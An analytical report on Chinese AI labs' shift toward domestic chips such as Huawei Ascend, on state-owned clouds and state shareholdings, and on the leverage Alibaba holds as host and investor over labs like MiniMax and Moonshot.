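The chip work that Zhipu described for GLM-5 was for running the finished model, and the same is true of GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026. Zhipu said it served GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips, at a cost per token close to that of mainstream Nvidia chips, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Chinese chips also handled all the requests when Zhipu tested the model anonymously as "Ox Alpha" before the release, Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reported. These are Zhipu's claims, but the test was public and drew a great many requests, so the service must have worked reliably. Zhipu would not name the chipmakers. The Chinese outlet LatePost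 thought they might be Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon.

There are signs that Zhipu is also moving its large training runs to Chinese chips. In July 2026 it finished building a data centre of about 1 gigawatt that uses only Chinese AI chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026). Bloomberg, as summarised in *Санкции США больше не мешают масштабировать обучение моделей* (2026), reported that the centre was partly in operation and was meant to train GLM models. Its source said Zhipu was already using several clusters of more than 10,000 non-Nvidia chips each. If Zhipu pre-trains its next large GLM model at the new centre, it will have done what no leading Chinese lab was known to have done as of June. So far the evidence is the data centre itself and an anonymous source, with no named model or technical report.

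### What DeepSeek has done on Ascend

DeepSeek's experience is useful evidence because the company has very strong engineers and Huawei's close attention. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips after officials encouraged it to do so. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. The sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on running the model. DeepSeek did not confirm the report, though it fits what the company did next.

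DeepSeek's V4 models, from 2026, show the same division of work. DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping calculation and traffic on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it sped up serving by 50% to 73%, but published only the CUDA version. In June the Shenzhen government announced that 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had been used for further training of the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex*, which may describe the same project, reports that training the model to solve planning and scheduling problems raised its average score on tests of such problems from 70.16% to 77.33%.

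Further training of this kind, however, is much smaller in scale than pre-training. The model had already learned language and programming, and the team used only about 10,000 examples for the main stage of this further training. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) described Chinese chip makers as successful at serving models but still struggling with training.

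In 2025 Huawei reported that it had pre-trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which achieved 30% of their theoretical speed. *MindVL*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues at Huawei, has the stated aim of changing the "common perception" that Ascend is unsuitable for this kind of work. It describes models that handle both images and text and were trained on Ascend from end to end. The largest has 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, so it probably started from DeepSeek's published weights. Huawei's results show that the company can pre-train models on Ascend when it makes the chips and can call on the people who wrote CANN, but not that a lab renting the same chips could do it on schedule.

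Serving on Ascend has improved quickly. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepSeek put the revenue at 118 yuan ($17.60) per chip per hour at its off-peak prices. That is nearly nine times the $2 an hour that MiniMax paid for H800s in 2025, although an Ascend 950DT may rent for a different price. Five months earlier, Yu had struggled to run a closely related model. DeepSeek was using newer chips, but it had also done much of the work that Yu found missing, and other labs can now skip some of that work by using DeepInfer. The program also runs on Nvidia chips, so labs can adopt it without committing to Huawei.

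DeepSeek now seems ready to try training on Ascend chips again. In November 2026 STAR Market Daily, citing several industry sources, reported that DeepSeek planned to train its V5 model on Ascend chips, using the Ascend 950 for pre-training, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This would be the most informative test yet, since DeepSeek reportedly failed in 2025. A strong V5 would suggest that other labs could follow within a year or so. DeepSeek probably would not announce a return to Nvidia chips.

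### Moonshot and MiniMax

In the known examples from the other two labs, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M4, Ascend chips run finished models. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reported in November that Moonshot and Zhipu were adopting Chinese chips faster after the US restricted renting chips abroad.

Moving their services to Ascend would free these two labs' Nvidia chips for training. A lab could therefore gain research computing without ever training on Ascend, but it would still depend on the Nvidia cluster's owner when training its next model.

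### How many Ascend chips there are

Ascend chips are also scarce. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. By the figures in the table, those 600,000 chips would match the speed of about 450,000 H200s. Huawei has not published how many it made. In autumn 2026, Eric Xu said Huawei estimated that Ascend outsold Nvidia in China. He also said Huawei had no plans to export its AI chips on a large scale because it could not meet demand at home.

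Two main bottlenecks limit the supply of Ascend chips. The first is making the processors. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which Chinese factories can't buy. Their older machines need several passes to print the finest patterns, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which has been under US export restrictions since December 2024. Huawei now equips the 950DT with memory of its own design, so it depends less on foreign suppliers, but it still has to make enough of it.

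DeepSeek seems to be among the first in line for Ascend chips. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor* reports that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre in Mongolia, probably meaning the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. On paper, that would be about as much computing as 80,000 H200s, or four times Moonshot's reported cluster at Alibaba. Huawei expects to release its next training chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. The newspaper also reports that DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips, so Huawei gains design help as well as revenue from supplying it. A smaller lab has less to offer and may have to wait, or rent from a cloud that ordered early.

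### Baidu's and Alibaba's own chips

Baidu's Kunlunxin has a small share of the market, but its chips can train models as well as run them. Baidu announced in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of them. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven platforms, including Kunlunxin, so Baidu could serve GLM-5 for Zhipu without Nvidia or Huawei chips.

Alibaba's Zhenwu chips matter more for the labs' dependence, because Alibaba both invests in labs and hosts their models, and M4 already runs on these chips. In November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, confirmed that the company was training its next generation of Qwen models on chips of its own design, HeadTopics reported. This could free up Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud for labs such as Moonshot, but Alibaba might also keep both kinds of chip for itself and its other customers.

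### Who becomes the host

A lab that moves to Ascend can use several kinds of host. One is Huawei's own cloud, where a single company supplies the machines, chips, kernels and technical help. Huawei also develops the Pangu models, so it competes with its customers, as Alibaba does. But it is not among the known shareholders of the three labs and would lose less if one of them failed.

Other clouds, including state-owned ones, buy Ascend chips and rent them out. China Mobile and Zhipu agreed on 6 November 2026 to combine China Mobile's computing centres with Zhipu's models, using Chinese chips, according to *揭秘智谱的国产卡训练管线，一支150人的"闭关"远征军*, a self-published column on Eastmoney. Using Chinese chips may therefore lead Zhipu to host its models with a state-owned company.

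If MiniMax moves work from Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud to Zhenwu chips in the same cloud, it becomes less exposed to US rules but depends on Alibaba for both hosting and chips. It would also have to adapt its software again if it wanted to leave. This is less of a problem with Ascend because several clouds have the same chips. However, Yu found that a working setup depended on particular versions of Huawei's software and on changes the user had made to it, which another host would have to reproduce.

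The last possibility is that the lab hosts itself, as DeepSeek is doing and as Zhipu seems set to do with its data centre. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 1-gigawatt centre could hold almost 700,000 chips, more than the number of 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. Even at an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost nearly $7 billion, about three times what Zhipu hoped to raise in Shanghai. So either the centre is still mostly empty, or other companies are paying for much of the equipment. If those companies own the chips and rent them to Zhipu, they are its hosts, even though Zhipu built the data centre.

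## State-owned clouds, public computing centres and state shareholders

A lab that adapts its models to Ascend chips can rent machines from Chinese state-owned clouds. State bodies also subsidise rented computing and buy shares in the labs. Depending on the arrangement, the state may own the machines a lab uses, have a vote in the lab, or have only a financial interest.

### The telecom companies' clouds

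The central government controls China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which carry the country's phone and internet traffic. China Mobile's state-owned parent held about 68.67% of the company's shares in June 2026, according to 中国移动's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). Income from calls and text messages is shrinking, and all three companies are putting more money into computing.

China Telecom and China Unicom measure their AI computing in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, about what 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips can do with 16-bit numbers. *中国电信2026年半年报* (张, 2026) gives China Telecom's figures for the first half of 2026, and China Unicom (中國聯通, 2026) published its own.

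| Company | Cloud or computing revenue | AI computing | Share in use, by its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | 61.8 billion yuan ($9.2 billion) | 70.8 EFLOPS | 94% |
| China Mobile | 52.9 billion yuan ($7.9 billion) | 112.7 EFLOPS, including leased machines | over 90% |
| China Unicom | 41.9 billion yuan ($6.3 billion) | not stated | over 74% |

The revenue figures include a lot besides AI, such as ordinary data centres and, at China Mobile, online storage for consumers. China Mobile's AI computing services brought in only 5.3 billion yuan ($790 million), though that was more than double the figure a year earlier. MiniMax paid Alibaba $75.6 million in the same six months, nearly a tenth of what China Mobile earned from all its AI computing customers. China Mobile therefore can't have many customers that spend as much as MiniMax.

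The last column mixes measures. China Unicom gives its 74% next to a count of 1.15 million standard racks, so the figure probably describes how full the data centres are, not how busy the chips are. Rack counts are also a poor guide to AI capacity. China Unicom counts every 2.5 kilowatts as one rack, so one Huawei CloudMatrix384 would count as 224 racks. China Telecom has more than 590,000 racks, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom outlines AI-driven transformation strategy* (2026), but they may not be the same size as China Unicom's.

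All three companies work with Chinese hardware to some extent, but none of their figures separate Ascend chips from other chips. China Mobile's Hubei branch and Huawei tested a service on an Ascend A3 SuperPoD, a large group of linked Ascend chips. The service stores the intermediate results of long prompts so that the chips don't have to recalculate them. The companies claim it can produce up to 372% more tokens on long texts, according to Telecompaper's *China Mobile, Huawei validate AI Inference Acceleration Solution* (2026). China Unicom is building centres with 10,000 chips each and has software that trains and runs models across different kinds of chip in different regions.

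China Telecom also manages other owners' machines through its Xirang platform, which covers more than 118.8 EFLOPS in total. If that includes all of China Telecom's own machines, the other owners supply about 48 EFLOPS. A lab that rents through Xirang may therefore deal with China Telecom but use chips that someone else owns.

### What the telecom companies buy from the labs and sell to them

In the best-documented contracts, the telecom companies are Zhipu's customers. ChinaTalk found that in the first nine months of 2025, telecom companies provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from on-premise models, which run on the customer's own machines, and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. Zhipu's second-largest customer that year was almost certainly the Ningxia branch of China Telecom. State-owned companies could therefore hurt Zhipu by buying less from it, whoever hosted its models.

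There is less evidence that telecom companies supply the labs. China Mobile's November 2026 agreement with Zhipu is the clearest case, but its size and terms are not public. Telecom companies may also be among the unnamed Chinese clouds that Zhipu and MiniMax list. Nobody has published a contract under which a telecom company rents training machines to Moonshot or MiniMax.

China Mobile resells access to the labs' models through MoMA, a platform it launched in May 2026 with more than 300 models, including Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and China Mobile's own Jiutian. The platform runs on Chinese chips, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國移動發布移動模型服務平台MoMA，首創Token集約化運營模式* (2026). Customers can ask for low cost, good results or a balance of the two, and the software chooses a model. If a model fails or has too many requests, the software switches to another within seconds.

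The labs get customers in government, finance and industry whom they might not reach by themselves. China Mobile gets something to sell on its machines and keeps the relationship with the customer. A lab whose users come through MoMA could lose them if China Mobile changed how the software picks models. China Mobile learns nothing about unpublished models this way.

Telecom companies also rent out data-centre space and power, usually to customers who bring their own chips. China Mobile's revenue from AI data centres was nearly six times as high as a year earlier, and its contracts for them exceed 7 gigawatts, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The contracted capacity is seven times that of Zhipu's new data centre, though China Mobile may not have built all of it. Some tenants could be private cloud companies, so a lab that rents chips from a private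 cloud might be using a building that belongs to a state-owned company. The state-owned company could cut the power but would have no obvious way to read the lab's files.

### City computing centres and the plan to link them

Cities and provinces also put public money into computing centres, alone or with companies. Labs can rent chips there from an owner that, unlike Alibaba or Huawei, has no rival model to promote. Cities hope the centres will attract AI companies. The centres also give Chinese chipmakers a customer, since the central government has reportedly told new state-funded centres to use only Chinese chips.

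China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, according to 24chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). Together they have more than 520,000 chips, but the 52 centres probably include some private ones.

The central government wants to connect the country's computing centres so that a company in one city can easily rent machines in another. The plan has eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. By September 2026 there were more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and important regions, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes for linking computing resources that belong to different owners, China Daily reported.

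Fast connections between cities are much more useful for serving models than for training them. China Mobile puts the average delay between its computing sites at under 12 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice. Within a cluster, a message between chips takes millionths of a second. If chips in a training run had to wait 12 milliseconds for each exchange, they would spend most of their time idle. Engineers can reduce the number of exchanges, as China Unicom presumably does in its training across regions, but a lab would still rather have 10,000 chips in one building than 1,000 in each of ten cities.

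The plan also gives the state information. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced in September that it now monitors computing power across the country. It is unclear whether the ministry can see how much an individual customer uses. If it can, it might notice, without asking the lab or its host, that a lab had started an unusually large training run, but it would not know how good the resulting model was.

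### Vouchers and idle machines

Some cities give companies *computing vouchers*, which cover part of the bill for rented machines. The rates and limits vary by city. In a hypothetical scheme, the city pays half of a company's bill, up to 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) a year.

1. A lab rents 512 chips for three weeks, as MiniMax did for the reinforcement learning of M1. The rent is $534,700.
2. The lab pays $267,350, and the city pays the rest.
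3. The computing centre receives the full price, and the lab has $267,350 left for another experiment.

This would greatly help a start-up with a few million dollars, but a large lab would soon use up the allowance. Moonshot's reported cluster of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour at the same price, so the city's contribution would reach its limit after about three days. China Daily says the national programme for cheaper computing is for small and medium-sized companies, and Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have probably outgrown most such schemes.

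Vouchers can also influence which host a young lab chooses. If a city accepts them only at approved centres, the lab has a reason to adapt its software to the chips there. It may stay after the vouchers run out, much as Moonshot seems to have stayed with Alibaba after spending its cloud credits.

A city gains more from vouchers when its computing centres have idle machines than when they are full. He Baohong, the chief engineer of a research academy for information technology in Beijing, told a conference in September that the focus of policy had shifted from building centres to whether companies can find and use the machines. The ministry's chief engineer also wanted computing to be used more efficiently. Neither gave a figure for idle chips, but their remarks suggest that some centres have spare capacity.

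That seems hard to reconcile with the telecom companies' claims that more than 90% of their capacity is in use. One explanation is that the idle machines are mostly elsewhere, in smaller centres with too few chips for a large model or with chips customers don't want. Companies may also count a machine as used once a customer has rented it, even if it sits idle. Either way, a lab can't assume that idle capacity would be suitable for its next training run.

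### Public funds that own shares in Zhipu and Moonshot

When a public fund buys shares in a lab, the lab gets cash, which it can use more freely than cloud credits. In return, the fund owns part of the company and may get voting rights or access to company information.

Several of Zhipu's shareholders are state-backed. *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025) names the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund and a development company from Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Two investment companies from Hangzhou joined in March 2025, when Zhipu raised 1 billion yuan. Chang and Li don't give the size of these stakes. But Zhipu was worth more than 20 billion yuan in September 2024, so unless its value had fallen, the March investors together bought less than 5%.

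Zhipu's founders and their allies controlled 36.96% of the votes in April 2025. Chinese company law requires major decisions, such as mergers, to win two-thirds of the votes cast, so the founders could block them. Share sales since then have probably reduced their percentage. The public funds normally have one vote per share, like other shareholders, and any special rights from early funding rounds normally end when a company lists in Hong Kong. To outvote the founders, the funds would have to act together and win over private investors. Beijing and Hangzhou might often disagree, since each city would like Zhipu's jobs and taxes for itself.

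China Mobile became a shareholder in Moonshot in its May 2026 funding round, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026). The investment arm of Meituan, a food-delivery company, led the round with just over $200 million, or about 1% of Moonshot's value. Lead investors usually pay the most, so China Mobile's stake is probably smaller. China Mobile's rights as a shareholder are not public.

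The investment firm CPE also took part. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面將完成20億美元融資，美團龍珠領投出資超2億美元* (2026) identifies it as the CITIC industrial fund. CITIC is a state-owned group, but the shared name doesn't establish that the state controls the fund.

In July, a Shenzhen fund and a technology fund linked to the national social-security fund also became shareholders in Moonshot, according to company records reported in ifeng's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which has 60 billion yuan ($9 billion), reportedly led Moonshot's $3.5 billion round that month. The source is 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a list that a WeChat account compiled from company records and news reports. The fund has not published its investments, and the list gives no amount for Moonshot.

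China Mobile's earlier investments suggest what it might want from Moonshot. It has a separate 26 billion yuan fund for companies useful to its own business. About 43 of the fund's 58 investments are in AI, quantum computing and robotics, by 战投观察's count. One of these companies already supplied China Mobile's cloud and began joint research with China Mobile after the investment. A similar arrangement with Moonshot could put Kimi into China Mobile's products or move Moonshot's work onto China Mobile's machines. MoMA offers Kimi, but that is not evidence of a special arrangement, because it also offers models from companies in which China Mobile has no known stake.

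### The state's shares in DeepSeek

DeepSeek has taken much more state money but has given very few votes in return. The national AI fund put about $150 million into its first round and had at one point planned to lead it, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. 战投观察 puts the fund's stake at 0.28%. At that size, the fund's votes can't decide anything. The fund might also have rights under a private agreement, such as a veto or access to information, which would matter more.

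China Mobile and China Telecom also invested in DeepSeek's second funding round. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* lists 31 new members of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. China Mobile holds 7.6522% of the partnership, so it indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek. If it contributed the same share of the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised, it paid about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

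State investors provided more than a fifth of the money in this round. Most outside investors again got no vote and only limited information. DeepSeek's founder still runs the partnership, through a company he owns 99% of. Some state investors stayed out because of this structure, but others accepted it. Many investors were competing for places.

DeepSeek raised more in this round than the entire national AI fund has available to invest. The fund would therefore struggle to buy a large stake in a leading lab at current prices, especially if the lab had other investors to choose from. A lab running out of money, however, might have to accept a state shareholder with stronger rights.

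### Government grants

Governments also give labs grants, which usually pay for a particular project or reward a company for meeting certain conditions. Zhipu and MiniMax both disclosed their yearly grants before listing. ChinaTalk calls Zhipu a "state-fund darling" and found that MiniMax had sought less government money. Grants give officials no shares or votes in a company, but a lab that hopes for another grant has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

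### How much computing the state supplies

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of June 2026, China Daily reported. China Telecom's own machines and those that China Mobile owns or leases provide 183.5 EFLOPS, about 8% of the total. Counting China Unicom and the city centres would raise the state's share, but no figures show by how much. The national total also includes machines that private companies keep for their own use. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives a total of 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September. The increase over those three months was more than twice the two telecom companies' combined capacity.

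The state has a larger share of ordinary cloud computing. The three telecom companies together hold about 30% of the public cloud market for basic computing and storage, compared with 27.9% for Alibaba and 9.5% for Huawei, according to Huxiu's *流量生意到头了！移动、电信卖算力，有胜算吗？* (2026). This figure covers the whole cloud market, so it can't be compared directly with the 8%, but the difference suggests that the telecom companies are stronger in ordinary cloud services than in AI.

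Private companies also seem to be investing faster than the state-owned telecom companies. China Telecom and China Unicom spent 56.5 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) on all their equipment and buildings, including phone networks, in the first half of 2026. The list price of the graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in October is about four times that amount. The buyers may pay less, but the telecom companies would still have to spend far more to catch up.

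For a lab that has lost its cloud provider, other providers' spare capacity matters more than their total capacity. Moonshot's reported 20,000 Nvidia chips amount to about 20 EFLOPS. If China Mobile and China Telecom use more than 90% and 94% of their machines respectively, together they have at most about 15 EFLOPS free. That capacity is spread over many sites, and Moonshot would have to adapt its training software to use some of the chips. To replace the Alibaba cluster quickly, the two companies would have to take machines away from other customers.

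## What an investor that hosts a lab's models can do to the lab

State-owned clouds could not quickly replace the cluster that Moonshot reportedly rents from Alibaba, so Alibaba's powers as host and investor matter. An investor that hosts a lab's models can learn about the lab by running its machines, deny it computing under their contract, and use its shares to try to direct the lab. The best evidence comes from Alibaba and MiniMax, because Alibaba publishes its standard cloud terms and MiniMax has to disclose who holds its voting rights.

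### What a host learns from its own records

A cloud company has to count chips and hours to bill its customers. Under Alibaba Cloud's international membership agreement, customers authorise it to collect information about the machines they rent, including their specifications and whether they are running. Records like these are enough to estimate the size of an AI lab's training run.

Suppose a host sees a lab keep 20,000 H800 chips busy for 60 days. Each chip can do about 990 trillion operations per second, and a well-run training program might use 35% of that, so the run would take about 36 trillion trillion operations. Training needs roughly six operations per token for each parameter that processes the token. The lab could therefore be training a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token on 60 trillion tokens of text, or one that uses 200 billion on 30 trillion. The host can't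 tell from its billing records which model the lab is training or whether it is any good.

An investor that hosts a lab's models can probably tell training from serving, because training keeps all the chips working in step day and night, while the load from serving rises and falls with users' waking hours. If a lab suddenly rents far more machines for training, its host may be the first outsider to know.

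People at Alibaba may know such things about Moonshot. Bloomberg's sources said that some Alibaba staff were disappointed when Kimi overtook Qwen because the two teams had comparable training resources. Someone must have had an idea of Moonshot's resources to make that comparison, although it could have come from gossip between engineers.

The contract limits what a host may do with this knowledge. In Alibaba Cloud's *Product Service Agreement* (2018), the standard contract for mainland customers, each side promises to use the other's confidential information only for purposes related to the agreement and to share it only with employees who work on it. Using a lab's records to plan Qwen's next training run would presumably break that promise, but the lab would have trouble finding out.

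### Could the host read the weights?

Alibaba Cloud promises in its *Security Compliance FAQs* not to access or use customers' content without their consent, but its contracts allow more. Under the mainland agreement, it may use customers' data to provide the services they order, and it must cooperate with lawful requests from state authorities for that data. Under the international agreement, it may also access a customer's content when acting on a suspected breach of its terms, or because of a legal claim against itself or its affiliates.

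These are legal limits, and a lab that doesn't want to rely on them can encrypt its stored files. With this *encryption at rest*, anyone who copies the files without the key gets nothing useful. If the lab keeps the key on its own premises, the host's staff can't read a stored checkpoint, but if it uses the host's key-storage service, it has to trust the host again.

Storing encryption keys with the host gives the host another way to deny service. Under Alibaba Cloud's terms for pay-as-you-go key management, a customer who falls behind on payments can keep using existing keys for seven days, after which the service stops. A lab in a billing dispute could then be unable to open any of the checkpoints it still has on disk.

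Encryption at rest doesn't protect a model while it is running, because chips can't practically multiply encrypted numbers. Alibaba Cloud normally manages everything below the operating system, and the customer manages the programs above it, so the host can in principle see what those programs do.

Encryption *in use*, which the industry calls confidential computing, is meant to close this gap. It works roughly like this:

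1. The lab encrypts the weights before it sends them to the host, and keeps the key.
2. The chip starts in a protected mode that shuts the host's own software out of its memory.
3. The chip sends the lab a report on its mode and software. It signs the report with a secret number that the manufacturer put into the chip at the factory.
4. The lab checks the signature and sends the key to the protected area.
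5. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model. Data that leaves the protected area is encrypted again.

Nvidia introduced a mode like this for its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H200. A host still has to set up its servers for it, and the main processor in each server needs similar protection. It is unclear whether Moonshot or MiniMax uses the mode on the machines they rent. The mode suits serving better than training, because the thousands of chips in a training run constantly exchange partial results, and that traffic needs protection too. Nvidia's Blackwell generation added encryption for the fast links between chips, but US rules keep Blackwell chips out of China.

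It is also unclear whether any cloud offers an equivalent for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips or Alibaba's Zhenwu chips. Even if one does, the lab has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because the signature in step 3 depends on the secret number the manufacturer put into the chip. The manufacturer is also the host when a lab uses Zhenwu chips in Alibaba's cloud or Ascend chips in Huawei's, but not when it uses Nvidia chips in Alibaba's. A lab that moves to Chinese chips to escape US rules may therefore lose some protection against its host, unless it rents Ascend chips from a third company.

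A lab may also choose to hand over its weights. When a cloud sells a lab's unpublished model to the cloud's customers, the cloud's staff may run the model, and the lab then relies mainly on its contract for protection. MiniMax's M4 runs on Alibaba's Zhenwu system, but it isn't clear whether Alibaba or MiniMax operates the service.

If a host copied a lab's unpublished weights, the public might never hear about it. The host would have broken its contract and probably the law, and the lab might prefer to settle quietly before a share sale. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that copying is rare. A better reason to think so is that Alibaba's cloud also holds the secrets of many other companies, and it could lose a lot of those customers over one theft.

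### Ending or suspending the service

Denying a lab computing takes no technical skill, and Alibaba's standard mainland terms leave it plenty of room. Under the *Product Service Agreement*:

- Alibaba Cloud may end the agreement on 30 days' notice, without having to give a reason. It refunds any unused prepayment.
- If the customer breaks the terms, or if Alibaba Cloud decides that the customer's usage is "abnormal", it may restrict, suspend or end the service at its own discretion. The customer bears the losses.
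- After a serious breach, Alibaba Cloud may end the service early and delete all the customer's data.
- When a service ends, Alibaba Cloud keeps the data for a limited period and then deletes it for good. It has no duty to return or export the data.
- Alibaba Cloud's liability can't exceed what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and it doesn't pay for lost profits.

These are Alibaba's default terms. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, so MiniMax's may be more favourable to it. In its August 2026 circular, MiniMax summarised the prices and caps but not the notice period, and committed to posting the full agreement on the stock exchange's website for 14 days.

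With 30 days' notice, a lab could copy out its files. A checkpoint from a large training run might take up 30 terabytes, which would take about seven hours to move over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. A lab with a video generator might well have a petabyte of training video, which would take nine days. But the lab would also need another cluster and have to test its training program there. Moonshot could hardly find 20,000 Nvidia chips in China within a month. A sudden suspension for "abnormal" use would be worse, because the lab might not be able to copy anything out until the dispute was over.

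The limit on liability would also make a lawsuit less of a threat. MiniMax paid Alibaba at most about $152 million in the 12 months to June 2026. If the standard limit applied, MiniMax could win no more than that, or about 2% of the company's value at its issue price of HK$165 a share. Chinese contract law doesn't let companies exclude liability for property losses they cause deliberately or through gross negligence, so a court might set the limit aside if Alibaba broke the contract to hurt a rival. But giving 30 days' notice under the standard terms wouldn't break the contract. A court in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, would hear the case.

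### Rationing and prices

A host can slow a lab down by keeping its existing machines running and declining to add more. In the international agreement, Alibaba Cloud reserves the right to "limit, deny or create different levels of access" for different users. The published mainland terms don't oblige it to sell a customer more than the customer has already ordered, and an unpaid order lapses if the service sells out.

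Rationing is the easiest of these powers to use, because when chips are scarce the investor can refuse a lab's request for more without inventing an excuse. The closest known case is Moonshot's shortage after the release of Kimi K3, though nobody has reported that Alibaba refused it chips. A lab that can't get extra chips to serve its models has to turn customers away, as Moonshot did. If the shortage affects research instead, the lab may slowly fall behind without knowing how much faster it could have progressed.

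Raising prices is a weaker way to pressure a lab that has money. Under its mainland terms, Alibaba Cloud may change its prices and promises only its "best effort" to announce changes beforehand. MiniMax pays the standard rates, so raising its price would normally mean raising everyone's, and some of Alibaba's other customers would leave. Moonshot could also afford an increase. Its annual revenue rate is expected to reach $2 billion by December, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. At roughly $350 million a year for 20,000 chips, a 20% increase would cost it $70 million a year.

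Hong Kong's rules on deals with insiders make MiniMax unusually vulnerable to price increases, because its cap on spending with Alibaba is set in dollars. If Alibaba raised its prices by half, the proposed $300 million cap for 2026 would buy only two-thirds as much computing, however much cash MiniMax had. To buy more, MiniMax would have to ask its shareholders for a higher cap. In August and September 2026 this took 20 days from the circular to the meeting, not counting the time to negotiate and write the documents. The founder can get a higher cap approved, so the delay would be more a nuisance than a danger, unless it came during a training run.

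### Alibaba's votes and board seat at MiniMax

To direct MiniMax, Alibaba would need to win votes among MiniMax's shareholders or directors. Only Yan Junjie, the founder, and Yun Yeyi, the president, hold the company's ten-vote (Class B) shares. The figures below are calculated from MiniMax's share counts for 21 August 2026 and exclude unexercised options.

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of votes on most matters |
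|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie | 22.7% | 69.1% |
| Yun Yeyi | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Alibaba | 11.4% | 3.7% |
| Everyone else | 64.0% | 20.7% |

Yan can therefore outvote everyone else combined. Tencent has even less voting power than Alibaba. It held 2.37% of the shares and 0.7% of the votes after the January listing, according to Taibo's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026). MiniMax has issued more shares since then.

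Alibaba couldn't easily buy control either. Under Hong Kong's listing rules, a ten-vote share loses its extra votes when the founder transfers it. If Yan sold Alibaba all his Class B shares, Alibaba would own a third of the company but have only about 28% of the votes. It would still need the support of many other shareholders to win a vote.

Every share has one vote on a few reserved matters, which include changes to the company's constitution, the choice of independent directors and auditors, and a voluntary winding-up. Alibaba has 11.4% of the votes on these matters. Changing the constitution takes three-quarters of the votes cast, so Alibaba could block a change on its own if holders of less than about 45% of the shares voted. That might protect Alibaba as a shareholder, but it would not let Alibaba decide which model MiniMax trains or whether MiniMax publishes the weights.

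Alibaba also has one of the nine seats on MiniMax's board. Its representative, Chen Yingjie, has worked for Alibaba since 2012 and runs its strategic investment department. He can argue against a proposal, but he can't outvote the four directors who are MiniMax executives, including Yan, who chairs the board.

Chen's board seat is more useful for getting information than for directing the company. Directors normally see budgets, fundraising plans and major contracts before the public does, and perhaps plans for the next model. This information complements the cloud records, which show how much computing MiniMax uses but not what for. Chen has a duty to act in MiniMax's interest and shouldn't pass its secrets to the Qwen team. He also abstained when the board considered the Alibaba contract, but he still knows whatever he has read or heard at other meetings.

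In the circular, MiniMax states that none of its directors or their close associates has an interest in a competing business. This must cover only personal interests, since Chen's employer makes Qwen.

Alibaba could also put pressure on MiniMax by selling its shares. It holds 39.7 million, more than the 35.6 million that MiniMax sold in July 2026 to pay for research. If Alibaba sold its whole stake while MiniMax was trying to raise money, the share price would probably fall and MiniMax would raise less. Alibaba would lose money on its own shares too, and it could do this only once.

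### What is known about Moonshot

Moonshot shareholders' voting rights are not public. The Straits Times reported that the company has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. The listing documents, once published, should show how many votes Alibaba has and whether it appoints a director.

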